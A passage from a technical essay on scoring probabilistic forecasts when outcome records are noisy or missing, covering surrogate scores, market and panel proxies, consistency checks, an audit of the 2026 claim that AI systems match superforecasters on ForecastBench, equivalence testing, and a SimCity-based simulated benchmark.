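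An improvement of 0.0017 is minor. The gain is much larger on a question set with many near-certain events, provided those events are as prone to recording errors as the others. If the errors occur mostly on questions whose answers were in doubt, the problem is smaller.

Recording errors also distort calibration checks. If 3% of answers are reversed, events that a perfect forecaster puts at 98% are recorded as happening only 95% of the time, so the forecaster looks overconfident. The effect is worst for rare events. Events with a 1% chance are recorded as happening 3.9% of the time, and three out of four of those recorded "yes" answers are mistakes. An evaluator who wants to measure skill on rare events should check every "yes" by hand.

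### Scoring a forecast of the record

One repair is to convert the forecast before scoring it. If a forecaster reports a probability f and outcomes are recorded wrongly at rate e, the evaluator scores f + e(1 − 2f), which is the probability of a recorded "yes" if f is correct. With an error rate of 3%, a forecast of 98% is scored as 95.1%, and a forecaster who believes 98% again gets the best expected score by reporting 98%. The conversion also removes infinite penalties from the log score, since a forecast of 100% becomes 97%.

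In *Properization*, Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) discuss the same repair for forecasts of a number. If the measuring instrument adds random error, the evaluator can blur the forecast distribution by the same amount and then compute the CRPS. For a bell-shaped wind forecast with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second and a gauge whose error has a standard deviation of 1, the blurred forecast has a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.2. Brehmer and Gneiting show that blurring the observation instead, as other researchers had proposed, is not proper, because forecasters would then do best by reporting a distribution they had already blurred.

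Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, separates two problems that noisy records cause. Ordinary scores favour good forecasts of the record over good forecasts of the truth, and they also change with the quality of the records. Blurring the forecast solves only the first. For the Brier score, the expected score after blurring is

(1 − 2e)²(f − p)² + p(1 − p) + e(1 − e)(1 − 2p)².

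The last term depends on how carefully outcomes are recorded. On events with a latent probability of 98%, a perfect forecaster's average score would be 0.020 with clean records, 0.029 with 1% errors and 0.046 with 3% errors. If a platform improves its record keeping from one year to the next, every forecaster on it appears to improve.

In the first term, noise multiplies the forecaster's squared error by (1 − 2e)², so a mistake on a badly recorded question counts for less than the same mistake on a well-recorded one. Differences in recording quality could therefore reverse the ranking of two forecasters who are good at different kinds of question.

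### Reweighting the score

Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, correct the score itself. They allow two error rates. Write e₁ for the chance that an event that happened goes down as a "no", and e₀ for the chance that an event that didn't happen goes down as a "yes". Let S(f, 1) and S(f, 0) be the ordinary scores of a forecast f when the event happens and when it doesn't. The *surrogate score* is

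- for a recorded "yes": [(1 − e₀)S(f, 1) − e₁S(f, 0)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀)
- for a recorded "no": [(1 − e₁)S(f, 0) − e₀S(f, 1)] / (1 − e₁ − e₀).

To check that this is unbiased, suppose the event happened. The record is "yes" with probability 1 − e₁ and "no" with probability e₁. When we weight the two lines by these probabilities and add them, the S(f, 0) terms cancel, and the coefficient of S(f, 1) is (1 − e₁)(1 − e₀) − e₁e₀, which equals 1 − e₁ − e₀. Dividing by the denominator leaves S(f, 1). The same calculation for an event that didn't happen leaves S(f, 0). On average, the forecaster therefore gets the same score as with correct records.

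With 3% errors in both directions, a forecast of 98% has a surrogate Brier score of −0.030 for a recorded "yes" and 0.991 for a recorded "no". Unlike an ordinary squared error, the first score is negative, because it has to offset the large penalty when an event that happened is recorded as "no". If the event happened, the average is 0.97 × (−0.030) + 0.03 × 0.991 = 0.0004, which is the Brier score the forecast would get if the outcome were recorded correctly.

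Ferro proposes an "error-corrected" score that must also equal the true score when averaged over recording errors. For a yes-or-no event, this requirement gives two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is Liu and Chen's formula. Ferro applied his method to forecasts of tornadoes and aircraft icing, among other examples.

Removing the bias increases the variance of the scores. The gap between a forecast's two possible scores grows by a factor of 1/(1 − e₁ − e₀), and the recorded outcomes vary more than the true ones. When both error rates are 3%, the variance rises by 16% for events with a latent probability of 70%, and by 168% for events at 98%. The number of questions needed to compare two forecasters rises in proportion to the variance. Distinguishing a forecast of 60% from a correct 70% would take about 760 questions instead of 660, and distinguishing 90% from a correct 95%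 would take about 1,000 instead of 600.

Blurring has the same drawback. For the Brier score with a single error rate e throughout, the paired difference between two forecasters' blurred scores is (1 − 2e)² times the difference between their surrogate scores, so any significance test gives the same result under both. The surrogate score is the better choice when error rates vary between questions, or when an evaluator wants to compare results across years or platforms.

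When the recorded outcome is "yes", the surrogate log score subtracts a share of the penalty the forecast would have received for a "no". That penalty is infinite for a forecast of 100%, so the forecaster gets an infinitely good score whenever "yes" is recorded. An evaluator who uses this score has to cap the forecasts first, and blurring is probably safer.

### Finding the error rate

Both repairs need the error rate, which a small audit estimates only roughly. Suppose an evaluator assumes 3% but the true rate is 1%. On events with a latent probability of 98%, a forecast of 100% gets the best expected surrogate score. Without correction, the best-scoring forecast would be 97%, which is closer to 98%. If the true rate is 5%, the best forecast under the surrogate score is 96%. The audit of 100 machine-written questions is compatible with all three error rates.

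Estimating a 3% error rate to within one percentage point requires checking about 1,100 answers. The expert who checked Bosse and colleagues' questions took an average of 13 minutes on each, so checking 1,100 would take around 240 hours, and checking all 1,499 would take about 325. With that much work involved, it makes more sense to correct answers than to estimate how many are wrong.

The most useful answers to check are the surprising ones. On events with a latent probability of 98%, about 5% of recorded answers are "no", and these contain 98% of the errors. The evaluator should define "surprising" by the average forecast of all the competitors. Checking only the answers that surprise one favoured system would remove the errors that hurt it and leave those that helped it.

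Liu and Chen also show how to estimate error rates without knowing any true answers. Three resolvers, who can be people or AI agents, answer each question. The evaluator records how often a given resolver says "yes", how often a given pair both do, and how often all three do. These frequencies determine the two error rates and the share of events that happened, as long as the evaluator knows whether that share is above or below half. The method assumes that the resolvers' mistakes are independent of one another given the true answer. Copies of the same AI agent clearly violate this assumption, and the estimated error rate would be too low. A person, a search agent and a script that queries the original database would come closer to meeting it.

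### Working out what probably happened

A third approach treats the recorded outcome as evidence of the true one. Bessac and Naveau (2021), in *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations*, score a forecast by its expected score given the observation. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator works out the probability r that the event happened, given the record, and gives the forecast f the score rS(f, 1) + (1 − r)S(f, 0).

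In the earlier example, the event has a latent probability of 98% and 3% of outcomes are recorded wrongly. A "no" record has two possible explanations. Either the event happened and the organizer recorded it wrongly (probability 0.98 × 0.03 = 0.029), or it didn't happen and the record is right (0.02 × 0.97 = 0.019). By Bayes' rule, r is 0.60, so even after a "no" the event more likely happened than not.

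For numerical forecasts, this method moves the observation toward the average. Suppose temperatures at a site average 10 degrees with a standard deviation of 3, and the thermometer's error has a standard deviation of 1 degree. If it reads 20, the best estimate of the true temperature is 19, with a remaining variance of 0.9. A forecast of 18 has a raw squared error of 4. Ferro's correction subtracts the thermometer's error variance and gives 3. This method gives the expected squared error given the reading, which is the squared difference between 18 and 19 plus the remaining variance, or 1 + 0.9 = 1.9.

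Ferro's correction and the expected score given the observation both have the same mean as the score against the truth. Naveau and Bessac (2018), in *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models*, prove that the expected score given the observation never has a larger variance than Ferro's correction. The expected score also varies less than the score against the truth.

That advantage depends on the evaluator knowing how likely the event was before seeing the record. Weather services can estimate this from decades of measurements, but a question about a court case has no such history. Using a single base rate for all questions doesn't work either. If 30% of the events in a set happen and the evaluator applies that figure to an event that had a 98% chance, the best expected score goes to a forecast of 89%, which is worse than the 95% that would score best with no correction.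 Forecasters who knew more than the base rate would be penalised. The surrogate score is therefore safer for one-off questions, despite its higher variance.

### Unbiased proxies and the choice of loss

Econometricians have long faced a similar problem, because nobody can observe a share price's volatility directly. They often use the squared daily return as a proxy for that day's variance. If the average return is zero, this proxy is right on average but usually far off on any given day.

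Patton (2011), in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*, showed that squared error still ranks forecasts correctly when a noisy proxy such as the squared return replaces the true variance. So does a loss called QLIKE, which adds the logarithm of the forecast to the ratio of the proxy to the forecast. Many other loss functions don't. If returns are normally distributed, the best forecast under absolute error is the median squared return, which is only 45% of the true variance. If the evaluator instead applies squared error to the square roots of the forecast and the proxy, the best forecast is 64% of the true variance. More data makes these rankings more precise but doesn't correct the bias.

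Squared error and QLIKE work because the difference between two forecasts' losses is linear in the proxy, so proxy errors that average zero don't change the average difference. The Brier and log scores have the same property if the evaluator scores a forecast f against a proxy x as xS(f, 1) + (1 − x)S(f, 0). The surrogate score is one example. With 3% errors, it is equivalent to setting x to 1.03 for a recorded "yes" and −0.03 for a recorded "no".

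The proxy has to be unbiased given everything the forecasters know. If its errors are related to the forecasts, the comparison fails even under squared error.

### Questions that have not resolved yet

The simplest way to treat missing outcomes is to leave those questions out, but this can bias the results badly. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening each year, and a question asks whether it will happen within five years. The correct forecast is 41%. After one year, a tenth of such questions have resolved, all of them "yes". On those questions, the correct forecaster has a Brier score of 0.35, while someone who always says 100% gets a perfect score of zero.

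Paleka and colleagues found questions of this kind in published benchmarks. At least 3.8% of the questions in one set had resolved early, and in another set at least 10% were trivial to answer for anyone who knew they had already resolved. Evaluators can fix this by including a question only if they could have confirmed every possible answer by the scoring date.

That rule excludes long-range questions altogether until their deadlines pass. An evaluator who can't wait needs a stand-in for the outcome.

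### Market prices as a stand-in

A prediction market's price is an obvious candidate. Call the price m. The squared distance between a forecast and the price is

(f − m)² = (f − p)² − 2(f − p)(m − p) + (m − p)².

If the price is typically off by 0.05, the last term averages 0.0025. For a fair coin toss, the corresponding term with a real outcome is p(1 − p) = 0.25, a hundred times as large. When the middle term averages zero, it takes only about eight prices to distinguish a forecast of 60% from a correct 70%, compared with about 660 real outcomes.

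The middle term rewards forecasters for sharing the market's errors. A forecaster who copies the price gets a perfect score of zero, while one who knows every latent probability averages 0.0025. Partly shared errors also help. If a forecaster and the market are each off by 0.05, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6 because both rely on the same news, the forecaster averages 0.002. That is still a better score than the one for knowing every latent probability, and adding questions makes this wrong ranking more certain.

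ForecastBench, a benchmark that regularly adds new questions about real events, has used crowd forecasts to score questions that had not yet resolved. Paleka and colleagues point out that an AI system able to look up the crowd's forecast can match it by copying it. They suggest giving every system the market price and measuring how much the system improves on it. This is a better test of forecasting skill, but evaluators must wait for real outcomes to use it.

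A later price is harder to copy, because a system that forecasts on the first of the month can't look up the price on the thirtieth that the evaluator will score it against. In a market that uses information well, the expected later price equals the latent probability, both given today's information, so the later price is the kind of unbiased proxy that Patton's result requires. It also varies less than the final outcome. But real markets have persistent biases, such as overpricing long shots, and a system that learned to predict those biases would score better than one that predicted the events.

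Scoring forecasts against market prices is good enough to catch a broken system or track a weak one as it improves, but it can't show that a system is better than the market.

### Panels and other forecasters as a stand-in

Where no market exists, an evaluator can ask a panel of experts for forecasts and score everyone else against the median. Liu and Chen call this family of methods *proxy scoring*, in which an unbiased proxy replaces the outcome in a proper score. Like a market price, an expert median is unbiased only if the experts' errors are unrelated to the forecasters' errors.

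Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a way to score forecasts on questions that may never resolve, such as the risk of human extinction this century. Forecasters predict the median forecast of a separate group of skilled forecasters, who in turn predict the first group's median. If everyone expects the other group to think hard and get close to the truth, the best strategy is to think hard too. But a forecaster who believes the risk is 20% and expects the other group to say 3% does best by saying 3%. The method therefore discourages forecasters from reporting insights that others lack.

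Scoring forecasters against one another also doesn't check their forecasts against what happened. If everyone settled on 50% for every question, they would all predict the other group perfectly. Liu and Chen note that in older schemes of this type, honesty is a forecaster's best strategy only when the others are honest, and they cite experiments in which participants reached dishonest equilibria more often than the honest one.

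Their own scheme treats a randomly chosen forecaster's report as a noisy record of the outcome. It estimates that record's error rates from how often forecasters agree, then applies the surrogate score. With enough questions and forecasters, honest reporting is the best strategy whatever the others do, as long as each forecaster uses the same strategy on every question. In tests on seven sets of human judgements, people ranked much the same under these scores as under scores based on the true answers. The scores also came close to the real average Brier scores in a forecasting competition. But the scheme again assumes that forecasters' errors are independent given the outcome. AI systems trained on much of the same text are unlikely to meet this assumption, and if most of them share a mistaken view, a system that doesn't share it will score badly.

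### What consistency checks can detect

Consistency checks need neither outcomes nor a panel. If a forecaster gives each candidate in a two-person race a 60% chance, at least one forecast is wrong, whoever wins. An evaluator can run this check today for an election that is years away.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight language models, with various prompts, on ten kinds of check. One check asks about an event and its opposite, whose probabilities should add up to 100%. Another compares the probability that A and B both happen with the probability of A times the probability of B given A. To measure a violation, the researchers treat the forecasts as prices and calculate the profit that a trader could lock in whatever happens. For an event and its opposite with forecasts a and b, the guaranteed profit is

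−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)].

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.010, which the researchers used as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from adding up to 100%, but they give a profit of 0.057 because ten points matter more near certainty.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks that asked about an event and its opposite when the questions came from forecasting websites. It failed 56% of the checks that asked the same question in different words.

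Some checks predicted accuracy well and others barely did. The table gives correlations across models between the size of the violations, measured by the guaranteed profit, and the Brier score. A high correlation means that less consistent models tended to be less accurate.

| Check | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
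| A and B together | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Same question, reworded | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The simplest check, on an event and its opposite, was useless or misleading on the news questions. The high figure for conditional probability is the best of ten on a small group of models, so it probably overstates how well the method works. Part of every correlation also arises because stronger models do better at most things. A model's error rate on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam that involves no forecasting, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two question sets.

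A forecaster can pass many of these checks without knowing anything. Answering 50% to every question satisfies the checks on opposites and rewording. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to remove inconsistencies. It became more consistent on the checks it had adjusted for, but it didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy. If developers trained systems to pass consistency checks, passing them would probably no longer be strong evidence of accuracy.

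*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, an article by FutureSearch, the company behind the machine-written questions, reports that newer systems rarely fail the simple checks. It therefore looks for forecasts that are logically possible but implausible together. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts break no rule of probability, but they imply a 7 in 8 chance that Russia invades Austria if it invades any such country. A reviewing model finds such cases and revises the forecasts, and the size of the revisions measures the inconsistency.

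The company tested nine agents on 1,430 questions. The most consistent agent, which needed revisions averaging 0.96 percentage points per question, was also the most accurate, and the least consistent, which needed 2.04, was the least accurate. The rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85, although with only nine agents the true value could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 0.97. Differences in consistency were statistically significant for 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for differences in Brier score.

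The method can separate more pairs of agents and still rank them wrongly by accuracy, because it measures consistency. The score also depends on the reviewing model's judgments about what is plausible. An agent that makes the same judgments needs few revisions, whether or not those judgments are correct, so the method partly repeats the problem of scoring against a panel.

The revisions did contain some real information, but it took actual outcomes to show this. When FutureSearch scored the revised forecasts against those outcomes, all nine agents had improved, and four of the improvements were statistically significant. The gains ranged from 0.0003 to 0.0031 in Brier score and were generally larger for the less consistent agents. The earlier attempt to enforce consistency applied only logical rules, whereas this one had a capable model reconsider groups of related forecasts, which is extra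 forecasting work.

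## Checking a claim that AI matches the best human forecasters

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, the elite forecasters first identified by the Good Judgment Project. Eight days later, a company that sells superforecasters' services published a rebuttal. The dispute involves nearly every problem described so far, so it is a good worked example of how to audit such a claim.

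### The benchmark and the announcement

The institute's evidence comes from its own benchmark, *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is designed to ask only about events that haven't happened yet, so that no model can have seen the answers in training. Half of the questions, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. Software generates the other half, called dataset questions, from templates applied to share prices, counts of protests and similar data series. A forecaster's overall score is the plain average of the scores on the two halves.

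Superforecasters have taken part once, in July 2024. Over nine days, 39 of them forecast 200 questions, averaging eight forecasts per question. Their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.121 for the median forecast of 500 members of the public and 0.122 for the best AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three scores covered the same 200 questions, and a paired bootstrap gave a p-value below 0.001 for the superforecasters' lead over the model. The comparison was sound, except that it used crowd forecasts to score unresolved market questions.

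Every later comparison is between those 2024 human forecasts and AI forecasts on other questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported difficulty-adjusted scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, in *How well can large language models predict the future?* They projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

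In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* declared a "statistical dead heat", citing a Metaculus tournament of about fifty questions in which humans took the top two places and an AI system came third. Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It described the top system, from Cassi AI, as "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters, with a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers market questions the better test of judgement, since dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and working out base rates.

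The institute cautioned that the human forecasts were two years old, and that the statistical method connecting them to current AI forecasts becomes less reliable with time. It also noted that rankings could change as more questions resolved. Many of the confidence intervals overlapped so much that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

### Good Judgment's objections

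Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that the human forecasts are old. The superforecasters' entry dates from 2024, while AI developers keep improving their systems. This objection is serious, since the same people might do better today, partly because they can now use AI. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that top human forecasters already use AI for research.

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it loses business if customers come to believe that AI is as good. De Neufville, who thinks AI systems are now close to the best humans, works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, which has the opposite interest. Even so, he compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches.

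Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone", which is only half right. Karger and colleagues report that about halfway through the nine days, participants moved to a group stage where they could see one another's forecasts and reasons and discuss each question.

Another of its arguments relies on a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market, citing September 2025, when they held their forecast of a cut at 100% while the market price was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but a forecast of 100% improves on a market price of 92% by only 0.0064 in Brier score. The Fed makes eight such decisions a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen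 questions.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Superforecasters and current AI systems have not forecast any of the same questions, so comparing them requires adjusting for how hard each group's questions were. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, estimates that question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance on ForecastBench.

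For dataset questions, the institute fits a model in which forecaster i's Brier score on question j is

b_ij = a_i + d_j + noise.

Here a_i is the forecaster's general level and d_j is the difficulty of the question, which the model estimates from everyone who answered it. Subtracting d_j from each score and averaging gives the *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*.

Suppose superforecasters beat an old AI model by 0.03 on questions from 2024, and a new system beats the same old model by 0.03 on questions from 2025. The adjustment rates the superforecasters and the new system as equal, although they never answered the same question. This is right only if the old model was equally good in both years. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so it may do worse on later questions. Those questions would then seem harder than they are, and newer systems' adjusted scores would be too favorable. The institute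 therefore drops a model from the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cutoff. This means that linking 2024 to 2026 requires several intermediate models, each of which adds error.

Market questions need no such chain, because the market's own Brier score serves as the difficulty. If the market price is m, the forecast is f and the outcome is y, the adjusted score is

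(f − y)² − (m − y)².

If the average paired difference between the forecaster's score and the market's is negative, the forecaster beat the market. Using this difference to compare humans from 2024 with AI systems from 2026 assumes that markets were equally accurate in both periods.

The institute tested the adjustment on simulated data where the true ranking of forecasters was known. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports the results. The rank correlation with the true ranking was 0.91 for the difficulty-adjusted score, 0.81 for a peer score (which compares each forecaster with the others on the same question), 0.78 for a skill score relative to a reference forecast, and 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score. The adjustment is clearly worth making, but a correlation of 0.91 over a whole field is weak evidence for the order of the top two. On the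 real market ranking, only about 70% of the entries in the top quarter stay there after 50 days of data.

Subtracting the market's score is also fair only if a forecaster's edge over the market doesn't depend on the kind of question. Dominus found that the average entry did best relative to the market when the price was near 50%, so an entry with many such questions gets an advantage. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changes their adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

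The published leaderboard adds a further complication. It shows a *Brier Index*, which for market questions is

100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C)),

where C is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. As new questions resolve, C changes, and everyone's index changes with it. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, gave superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system 75.8. By August the superforecasters were at 75.6 and Cassi at 76.6. The superforecasters' forecasts and their adjusted score had not changed, but C had risen by 37%. Anyone who compares index values from different months will therefore see movements that have nothing to do with skill.

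The index is not strictly proper either, as the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in a correction to *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. On a single question with no adjustment, it reduces to 100 × (1 − |f − y|), the absolute-difference rule, which rewards exaggeration.

### Whether anyone beats the market

Good Judgment's remaining complaint is that AI systems may copy market prices, which ForecastBench includes in the question set. Bastani and colleagues had themselves documented this in GPT-4.5, whose forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt and were identical to them in 26 of 122 cases. But the superforecasters had the prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right".

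Copying market prices can't explain Cassi's position, because by Dominus's calculation a forecaster who submitted every price unchanged would have an index of 70.9, well below Cassi's 76.6. The institute's own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have done better to copy it exactly. Still, a shared price makes parity easier to find, because if humans and AI systems both start from the market price and adjust it a little, their forecasts will be close together whatever their skill.

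Dominus tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. For each one, he resampled the questions 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for its average difference from the market. Only Cassi and the superforecasters beat the market across their entire intervals.

Two apparent winners among 527 entries are about what chance would produce. An entry with no real edge over the market has a 2.5% chance of an interval that lies wholly on the winning side. 437 entries were clearly worse than the market, which leaves 90 that might be as good. If none of the 90 had a real edge, about two would still appear to beat it.

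The standard correction for this problem is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false results among those declared significant. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th smallest with 0.05 × k/527, and finds the largest k that passes. All results up to that k count as significant. For a single winner to count, its p-value has to be below about 0.0001. Cassi's was 0.004 and the superforecasters' was 0.017, so neither passes, and no entry demonstrably beats the market, while 442 entries are significantly worse than the market.

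The result depends on correcting for winners and losers separately, as Dominus evidently did. A single two-sided correction would raise the cut-off to about 0.04 because there are hundreds of clear losers. Cassi and the superforecasters would then pass, with two-sided p-values of roughly 0.008 and 0.034. But a 5% error rate on a list of more than 440 results allows for about 22 false ones, and both winners could easily be among them. Separate corrections are right if the question is whether anyone beats the market.

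Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should also get an uncorrected test, because other people had singled them out beforehand. That seems fair for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as a reference group. It is less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped this same leaderboard. Only questions that resolved after the July announcement would give Cassi a fresh test.

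Dominus refers to the price that forecasters "were shown", but the test's adjusted score subtracts the price on the day forecasts were due, ten days later. The newer price is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. Some of the 442 losers may therefore have matched the older price in their prompt, and the superforecasters probably beat the older price they saw by more than 0.0173. On the published leaderboard, 204 of 273 entries did no better than someone who copied the older price.

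The superforecasters' edge of −0.0173 comes from 57 resolved questions and has a 95% interval of −0.0354 to −0.0016, so it could be large or close to zero. The interval extends about 0.0169 either side of its centre. Narrowing that to 0.005, a factor of 3.4, would take 3.4² or about 11.4 times as many questions, roughly 650. Of the 90 market questions in the 2024 round, 57 had resolved two years later, so it would take about eleven rounds of that size.

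Cassi beat the market by 0.0220, with an interval of 0.0055 to 0.0403. Its margin over the market was 0.0047 larger than the superforecasters' margin. Because the two answered different questions, their uncertainties combine, and the interval for the gap runs from Cassi being 0.029 better to 0.020 worse. A deficit of 0.020 is as large as the overall lead that superforecasters had over GPT-4.5 in October 2025, when the institute still described them as ahead of every model.

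Murphy reached a similar result with paired tests on 400 past ForecastBench questions. The baseline used the market price on market questions and historical base rates on dataset questions, with no language model. Versions of Cassi and xAI's Grok from before the July announcement scored slightly better than the baseline, but not significantly. Murphy's own system did beat the baseline overall, by 3.4 index points, but its 2.3-point lead on market questions was not significant. His system also made its forecasts after the events, using a search tool restricted by date, and an automated audit flagged information from after the cutoff in 1.5% of the search results.

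### Bots against professionals on the same questions

Metaculus has run a cleaner comparison since 2024. In its FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, competes with a team of ten bots on the same questions. In spring 2026, the teams shared 99 questions. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots couldn't copy them. It picked the ten best of 173 bots by their results on 198 other questions, so lucky guesses on the shared questions couldn't affect the choice. A team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts.

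The score for each question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the human professionals gave to the actual outcome. This is the paired difference in log score, multiplied by 100 and with the sign reversed, so a negative score means the professionals did better. At a score of −20, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals.

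| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the summer result with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. This implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives the interval in the last row.

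The jump of almost 19 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so the bots almost certainly got closer to the professionals, although the two periods used different questions. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's finding that professionals had won every season "by a large margin", because the spring results did not appear until September, in Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. The further change from spring to summer is too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.784).

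These scores compare teams. Individually, nine of the ten professionals outscored every bot in spring, even though the two teams were nearly level, and four of the ten did so in summer. When Metaculus combined all 274 of the summer's bots instead of the best ten, the score against the professionals fell to −12.08. So the evidence of near-parity applies to a team of selected bots, and the average bot is still well behind.

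### Why "no significant difference" doesn't show equality

If a test finds no significant difference, the forecasters may be equally good, or there may have been too few questions to tell. In the Metaculus series, the bots scored −8.9 in Q4 2024, with an interval that just included zero, so they had reached parity by the standard of being "statistically indistinguishable". The next quarter they lost by 17.7. An evaluator who wants to announce parity under this standard can ask fewer questions. Metaculus warned that its spring result "should not be confused with a tie".

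An *equivalence test* starts from the hypothesis that the AI system and the human forecasters differ by at least a set margin, and calls them equivalent only if the data reject it. The evaluator first chooses the margin, which is the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The evaluator then runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against the AI system being worse by at least the margin and the other against its being better by at least the margin. Both tests reject when the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. With few questions the interval is usually too wide for that, so the evaluator can't claim parity just because the sample was too small to detect a difference.

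For the Metaculus teams, the 90% interval for the spring score runs from −4.3 to 1.8, so the bots and professionals would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3. The summer interval is about −5.6 to 5.0, so they would not count as equivalent even with a margin of 5. The summer score was closer to zero, with a p-value of 0.935, but it is weaker evidence of equality than the spring score because the results varied more from question to question.

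Pooling the two seasons, with more weight on the more precise one, gives about −1.0 and a 90% interval of −3.6 to 1.6. That would support equivalence within 4 points, which is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome 67% and giving it 70%. This margin is small enough for many purposes, though strictly someone should have chosen it before seeing the results. A customer who only needs to know that AI is no worse than the professionals can use just one of the two tests, the one that can rule out AI being worse by more than the margin.

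On ForecastBench, a margin of 0.02 in Brier score would be too generous, because that was the superforecasters' whole lead in October 2025. A margin of 0.01 seems more reasonable. If two forecasters are in fact equally good, the number of shared questions that gives an equivalence test an 80% chance of success is

n ≈ 8.6 × (standard deviation of the paired difference)² / margin².

The interval for superforecasters against the market implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If the standard deviation were similar for superforecasters against an AI system, a margin of 0.01 would require about 360 resolved market questions, and a margin of 0.005 would require about 1,450.

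The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but as of early December no results appear to be public. New human forecasts would answer Good Judgment's main objection and allow paired comparisons again. However, a round the size of 2024's would produce far too few resolved market questions to establish equality within 0.01, even if the scores were identical. For now, the data from ForecastBench's market questions don't establish parity, because the best AI system might still be better or worse than the 2024 superforecasters by up to 0.02 or 0.03.

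### A short audit checklist

- Find out exactly who is on each side, including whether they are individuals or teams, how the organizers chose them, and when each side made its forecasts.
- Check whether both sides answered the same questions. If they didn't, find out what connects the two sets and what that method assumes.
- Compare both sides with someone who copied the market price, and note the date of the price.
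- Count the entries that could have made the headline, and check whether anyone named this one before the data came in.
- Count resolved questions separately for each question type, and treat questions that depend on the same event as a group.
- Ignore a large p-value. Look at the confidence interval for the difference and compare it with a margin that somebody set in advance.
- Note who makes money from the answer, and recompute the main figure from the published forecasts if they are available.

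## Building a simulated world whose true probabilities can be measured

Each question in the parity dispute resolved once, so the evaluators could reduce the role of luck only by asking more questions and waiting. In a simulated world, an evaluator can rerun the future a thousand times for a single question, which gives the question's true probability to within about three percentage points.

### From a saved city to a measured probability

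One world in ForecastBench-Sim, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, is a city called Bruce. It comes with Micropolis, the open-source release of the 1989 city-building game SimCity. The researchers start the city from a fixed seed and let it run with no mayor, so nobody builds or demolishes anything. After 20 game years, they pause it and save a copy of the program's memory, called the snapshot.

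A script then writes the world report, which is all that forecasters see. At the snapshot, Bruce has a population of 23,520, one nuclear power plant and 74 tiles of rubble. The report also gives half-yearly figures for population, traffic, pollution, crime and land value, and lists the disasters so far.

There are 25 yes-or-no questions for each of four dates, three to ten years after the snapshot. They ask, for example, whether a tornado will strike, whether the nuclear plant will melt down and whether the population will be lower than it is now. Other questions ask for five percentiles of a number, such as the average pollution level.

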